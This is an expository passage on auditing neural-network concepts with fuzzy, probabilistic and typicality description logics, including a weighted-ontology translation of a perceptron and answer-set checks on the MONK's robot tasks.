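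Suppose a penguin probe fires on 10 pictures, and a bird probe fires on 1,000, including 9 of those 10. A third probe, for animals that can fly, fires on 900 of the 1,000 bird pictures. Penguin ⊑ Bird and Bird ⊑ Flies then both have a degree of 0.9, and a reasoner that accepts both will derive Penguin ⊑ Flies. But the third probe may not fire on any of the 10 penguin pictures, since 9 of them could be among the 100 bird pictures it doesn't fire on, and it may not fire on the tenth either.

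The general limit is

deg(A ⊑ C) ≥ deg(A ⊑ B) − (1 − deg(B ⊑ C)) · |B| / |A|.

The last term is large when B is much larger than A, because a small share of B can then contain all of A. If both degrees are 0.9 and the two sets are the same size, at least 80% of the As must be Cs. If B is twice as large as A, the guarantee falls to 70%, and if B is nine times as large, it falls to zero. In a taxonomy, the broader concept is often much larger than the narrower one, so this problem affects the chains that auditors care about.

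Combining two properties of the same concept is safer. If 90% of dolphins trigger the mammal probe and 90% trigger a probe for swimming, at most 10% lack each property, so at least 80% have both. The sizes of the other sets don't matter here. But the guaranteed overlap shrinks with each added property, and with ten properties at 90% each, there may be no dolphin that has all ten.

An auditor with a full table of which probes fire on which pictures can avoid the problem by counting the penguin pictures that trigger the flight probe. Without such a table, for example when the axioms come from a model's answers, the auditor needs a logic that allows for exceptions or degrees.

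### Three ways to soften "every bird flies"

Several families of description logic do this, but each softens a different part of the statement. The table shows how they would treat 1,000 birds, 900 of which fly.

| Logic | What the statement means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Every bird flies | False |
| Fuzzy | Every bird flies at least to some degree | Degree 0, if the other 100 can't fly at all |
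| Probabilistic | A randomly chosen bird flies with some probability | Probability 0.9 |
| Typicality | The most typical birds fly | True, if the flightless birds are less typical |

### Fuzzy description logics

In a fuzzy description logic, a concept assigns each thing a degree of membership between 0 and 1. The truth of C ⊑ D ("every C is a D") is the lowest truth value that the implication from C to D has for anything in the domain, so a single penguin that is fully a bird and can't fly at all lowers the truth of Bird ⊑ Flies to 0. Schwalbe and colleagues instead averaged the truth values over all pixels.

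Fuzzy logic tolerates small shortfalls in every example but no complete exception, while counting the examples that pass a cutoff tolerates a few complete exceptions but can fail because of small shortfalls. Suppose every dolphin picture has a degree of 0.9 for "dolphin" and 0.8 for "mammal". In Łukasiewicz logic, Dolphin ⊑ Mammal is then true to degree 0.9. With a cutoff of 0.85 for both concepts, all the pictures count as dolphins and none as mammals, so the share of dolphins that are mammals is 0.

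Chaining axioms also weakens fuzzy truth values less than it weakens shares. If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C are both true to at least 0.9, then A ⊑ C is true to at least 0.8 in Łukasiewicz logic, and to at least 0.9 in Gödel logic with the residuated implication. These bounds don't depend on the sizes of the sets, because both axioms hold to at least 0.9 for every member.

Fuzzy logic requires the auditor to choose the connectives, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose a picture is a mammal to degree 0.5 and a fish to degree 0.5. In Łukasiewicz logic, "mammal and fish" is true to degree 0, so the picture fully satisfies the disjointness axiom. In Gödel logic, the same statement is true to degree 0.5, and under the residuated implication the axiom's truth falls to 0. Oddly, Łukasiewicz logic also makes "it is an apple and it is an apple" true to degree 0 for something that is an apple to degree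 0.5.

Some fuzzy description logics also become undecidable once they allow general axioms of the form C ⊑ D, which means no program can determine in every case whether a statement follows from an ontology. *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2022) cites proofs of this, including one for a logic that uses Łukasiewicz connectives. Some researchers therefore allow only a finite number of truth values, such as 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Undecidability matters less to an auditor who only checks axioms on a fixed set of pictures, since a program can compute an axiom's truth value for each picture and take the lowest.

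### Probabilistic description logics

Probabilities express uncertainty about facts, while fuzzy degrees express vagueness. If a photograph shows a gray shape in fog, an observer may give it a 70% probability of being a dolphin. The shape either is a dolphin or isn't, and a clearer photograph would show which. A car seat, however, remains a borderline case of furniture no matter how much the observer learns about it.

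A lack of information and a borderline case are easy to confuse in data. Hampton points out that if 60% of people call chess a sport, each person may be unsure, or 60% may firmly believe that it is and 40% that it isn't. When McCloskey and Glucksberg's students judged the same items again, they changed their minds less often than they disagreed with each other, so individual uncertainty and firm disagreement probably both play a part. A probe trained on such labels might output 0.6 for chess, and we couldn't tell from that number alone whether the model lacks information or chess is a borderline case.

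A probabilistic description logic can attach a probability to a fact about one individual or to a general statement, such as that a bird flies with probability 0.9. It keeps the classical laws, so "a dolphin and not a dolphin" always has probability 0. If Dolphin ⊑ Mammal holds strictly, nothing can be more likely to be a dolphin than to be a mammal. Mammals and fish are disjoint, so the probabilities that an animal is one or the other can't sum to more than 1. If a picture of one animal is given probability 0.6 of showing a mammal and 0.6 of showing a fish, at least one number must be wrong.

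The drawback of using probabilities is that the probabilities of two statements don't determine the probability that both are true. If "brown" and "apple" each have probability 0.5, "brown and apple" can have any probability from 0 to 0.5. A reasoner can often return only a range, and someone has to supply more probabilities or assume independence to narrow it. General statements with probabilities also have the chaining problem. Even if every penguin is a bird, a probability of 0.9 that a bird flies implies nothing about whether penguins fly.

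### Typicality logics

A typicality logic adds an operator T that picks out the most typical members of a concept. T(Bird) ⊑ Flies means that typical birds fly, so flightless penguins don't contradict it. The ontology can also state that all penguins are birds (Penguin ⊑ Bird) and that typical penguins don't fly (T(Penguin) ⊑ ¬Flies). If the ontology instead said that all birds fly, these two axioms would imply that there are no typical penguins.

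This matches Hampton's reading of "chairs are furniture" as a claim about typical chairs, T(Chair) ⊑ Furniture. Adding CarSeat ⊑ Chair does not imply that car seats are furniture, because a car seat may not be a typical chair. On this reading, the students' judgments are consistent.

A good typicality logic should let exceptional members of a class inherit its other typical properties. Penguins don't fly, but we should still be able to conclude by default that they have feathers. In some logics, penguins inherit none of the default properties of birds because they are exceptional in one respect, a fault known as inheritance blocking. Giordano (2021), in *On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality*, argues that ranking typicality separately for each concept avoids this. Most of the standard rules for reasoning about what normally holds also remain valid in the fuzzy version, depending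 on how they are stated and on the choice of connectives.

Weights can determine who counts as typical. In an example by Giordano and Theseider Dupré, the ontology contains these statements:

- T(Bird) ⊑ Flies, with weight 20
- T(Bird) ⊑ HasWings, with weight 50
- T(Bird) ⊑ HasFeathers, with weight 50
- T(Penguin) ⊑ Bird, with weight 100
- T(Penguin) ⊑ Flies, with weight −70
- T(Penguin) ⊑ Black, with weight 50

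Reddy is a red bird that flies and has wings and feathers. Opus has wings and feathers, is black to degree 0.8 and doesn't fly. As a bird, Reddy scores 20 + 50 + 50 = 120 and Opus scores 50 + 50 = 100, so Reddy is the more typical bird. As a penguin, Reddy scores 100 − 70 = 30. If Opus is a bird to degree 0.8, it scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 120 as a penguin.

### Reading a neural network as an ontology

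These scores are weighted sums, and so are the sums that units in a neural network compute. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, use this to translate a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, into a weighted ontology. Each unit k becomes a concept C_k, and the unit's output for an input x is the degree to which x belongs to C_k. If unit j sends its output to unit k through a connection with weight w, the ontology gets the statement

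T(C_k) ⊑ C_j, with weight w.

Suppose a "dolphin" unit receives the output of a "fins" unit with weight 3 and of a "fur" unit with weight −4. It also has a bias of −1, a constant that the unit adds to its sum. The translation is

- T(Dolphin) ⊑ Fins, with weight 3
- T(Dolphin) ⊑ Fur, with weight −4
- T(Dolphin) ⊑ ⊤, with weight −1, since everything belongs to ⊤ to degree 1.

A picture with 0.9 for fins and 0.1 for fur scores 2.7 − 0.4 − 1 = 1.3 as a dolphin. One with 0.9 for fins and 0.8 for fur scores 2.7 − 3.2 − 1 = −1.5. The dolphin unit computes exactly these sums, then passes each through an activation function to get its output. With the common sigmoid function, the outputs are 0.79 and 0.18.

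If the activation function always increases, a higher sum means a higher output, so the pictures that the ontology ranks as more typical dolphins are the ones that activate the dolphin unit more strongly. This is the main step in Giordano and Theseider Dupré's proof that the network's activations form a model of the ontology, in the logical sense of "model". The proof also requires outputs above 0 and no higher than 1. The sigmoid function meets both conditions, but ReLU, which many newer networks use, turns every negative sum into 0 and has no upper limit.

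The translation is exact, but it doesn't test anything by itself. If a network has learned the wrong rule, the ontology will describe that rule exactly. The ontology's statements don't have to be true of the network's typical cases, because they only contribute to a score. The hidden units (those between input and output) also lack meaningful names, so an auditor has to label them like any other extracted concept.

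### Checking rules about robots

To check a further statement, an auditor can run a set of inputs through the network, record the activations and test the statement on them, much like the audits described earlier. Alternatively, a program can test whether the statement follows from the weights for every possible input. In the 2022 paper, Giordano and Theseider Dupré did this with answer set programming, in which a solver searches for all the solutions that satisfy a set of rules. Each solution corresponds to one possible input and the activations it produces. A further program keeps the solutions in which the input is a most typical member of the concept in question.

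They used two small networks for the MONK's problems, an old set of test tasks about robots. Each robot has six features, such as head shape and jacket color, encoded as 17 yes-or-no inputs. In the first task, a robot belongs to the class if its jacket is red or its head and body have the same shape. The network for this task has three hidden units and one output unit, and it classifies every robot correctly.

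They rounded each unit's output to the nearest multiple of 1/n to keep the number of truth values finite. For n = 1, 3, 5 and 9, the solver confirmed in less than 10 seconds each time that the robots with the highest output all satisfy the rule. They also tried two stricter rules, which removed either a shared octagonal shape or the red jacket as a way to qualify. The solver rejected both, so the check can tell the intended rule from close alternatives. The solver also confirmed descriptions of the hidden units. For example, the robots that activate one unit most strongly either have a red jacket or have neither a round head nor a round body.

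The network for the third task has only two hidden units and learned from data with some wrong labels. It wrongly rejects some robots but never wrongly accepts one, so the check should fail for the statement that typical rejected robots break the rule. It did fail with n = 1, but with n = 5 the solver confirmed the statement.

The network was the same in both cases. With n = 1, every output rounds to 0 or 1, so all rejected robots count as equally typical, including those rejected by mistake. With n = 5, there are six levels, and only the robots at the lowest level count as typical. The network's outputs were probably less confident for its mistakes, which put them at a higher level, where the check didn't cover them. The hidden units are rounded too, so for small n the solver checks a rather crude copy of the network.

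### How far the method scales

The six features allow only 432 different robots, so one could run all of them through the network and check the rules directly. The solver has to consider the same combinations, and their number grows exponentially with the number of features. Thirty independent yes-or-no inputs already allow more than a billion. Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2023) address this problem in *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases*, noting that the earlier work had given only an upper bound on the complexity, which lies above NP. For an image network or a language model, only the direct check is realistic, using activations recorded for a collection of inputs. The result then depends on the collection, as in any other audit.

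Giordano and Theseider Dupré suggest combining the network's ontology with strict axioms written by people. In their encoding, a strict axiom is a constraint that removes every solution that violates it. If an auditor added Mammal ⊓ Fish ⊑ ⊥ to the ontology, the solver would discard the inputs on which the network activates both concepts, and these are the inputs the audit is meant to find. The auditor should instead leave the axiom out and check whether the ontology entails it.

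### Where to keep crisp axioms

Softening isn't always appropriate, because some concepts have sharp boundaries by design. In a country where adulthood legally begins at 18, a person is fully a minor until their 18th birthday, even though the everyday concept "grown-up" is graded. Likewise, a length is never a mass, so a text that gives a distance in kilograms contains an error, however typical it is otherwise.

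Parthood is often crisp too. If a piston is part of an engine and the engine is part of a car, the piston is part of the car. But a violinist's hand isn't part of an orchestra, even though the hand is part of the violinist and the violinist is part of the orchestra. "Part" has two meanings here, and softening the transitivity axiom would hide that. The remedy is to use one role for physical parts and another for membership in a group.

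In such domains, the network's activations are still graded, but the grades reflect uncertainty. If a probe for "legally a minor" outputs 0.6, the model may lack information about the person's age, or the probe may be poor. The auditor can keep the axiom strict and treat the probe's output as a probability.

People's own concepts of furniture, sports and vegetables don't fully satisfy strict axioms, so a typicality axiom or a comparison with human judgments is more suitable for these categories. A single ontology will often need both strict and typicality axioms. Hampton mentions a study by Randall in which people called scrub oaks oaks, and oaks trees, but didn't call scrub oaks trees. Every scrub oak belongs to the oak genus, so an auditor can keep "scrub oaks are oaks" as a strict axiom. "Oaks are trees" is better as a statement about typical oaks.

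### When a logic is too soft to fail

The more exceptions a logic allows, the weaker the evidence a pass provides. An auditor could excuse almost any violation by lowering the required share, choosing Łukasiewicz connectives for disjointness, or calling the exceptions atypical. The third robot task shows that the number of rounding levels can also excuse violations, even when no one intends it to.

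Typicality is especially risky when activation strength determines which pictures count as typical. Without rounding, a single picture will usually produce the dolphin probe's highest output, so the truth of T(Dolphin) ⊑ Mammal depends on one picture out of perhaps 200. That picture is also unlikely to reveal an error. Similarly, the agent that ran past the coin behaved correctly in typical levels and made its mistake only in unusual ones.

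An auditor can measure this weakness by planting errors. Suppose the mammal probe fires on all 200 dolphin pictures, and the auditor changes its output to "no" on 40 of them, chosen at random. The degree measured by counting falls to 0.80. A typicality check misses the change 80% of the time if it uses only the strongest picture, and about 10% of the time if it uses the ten strongest. Real errors would probably be harder to catch, since they are more common among unusual pictures. The auditor should also choose the logic, the connectives and the thresholds before seeing the model's results.

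Another way to allow for exceptions is to name them in a strict axiom. Instead of T(Chair) ⊑ Furniture, the ontology could contain

Chair ⊓ ¬VehicleSeat ⊑ Furniture.

This exempts only car seats. If the model excluded a kitchen chair from furniture, the reasoner would still report it. It would also report a tree stump in a forest clearing, which 9 of Hampton's 20 students called a chair but not furniture. The auditor would then have to decide whether to add tree stumps to the exceptions.
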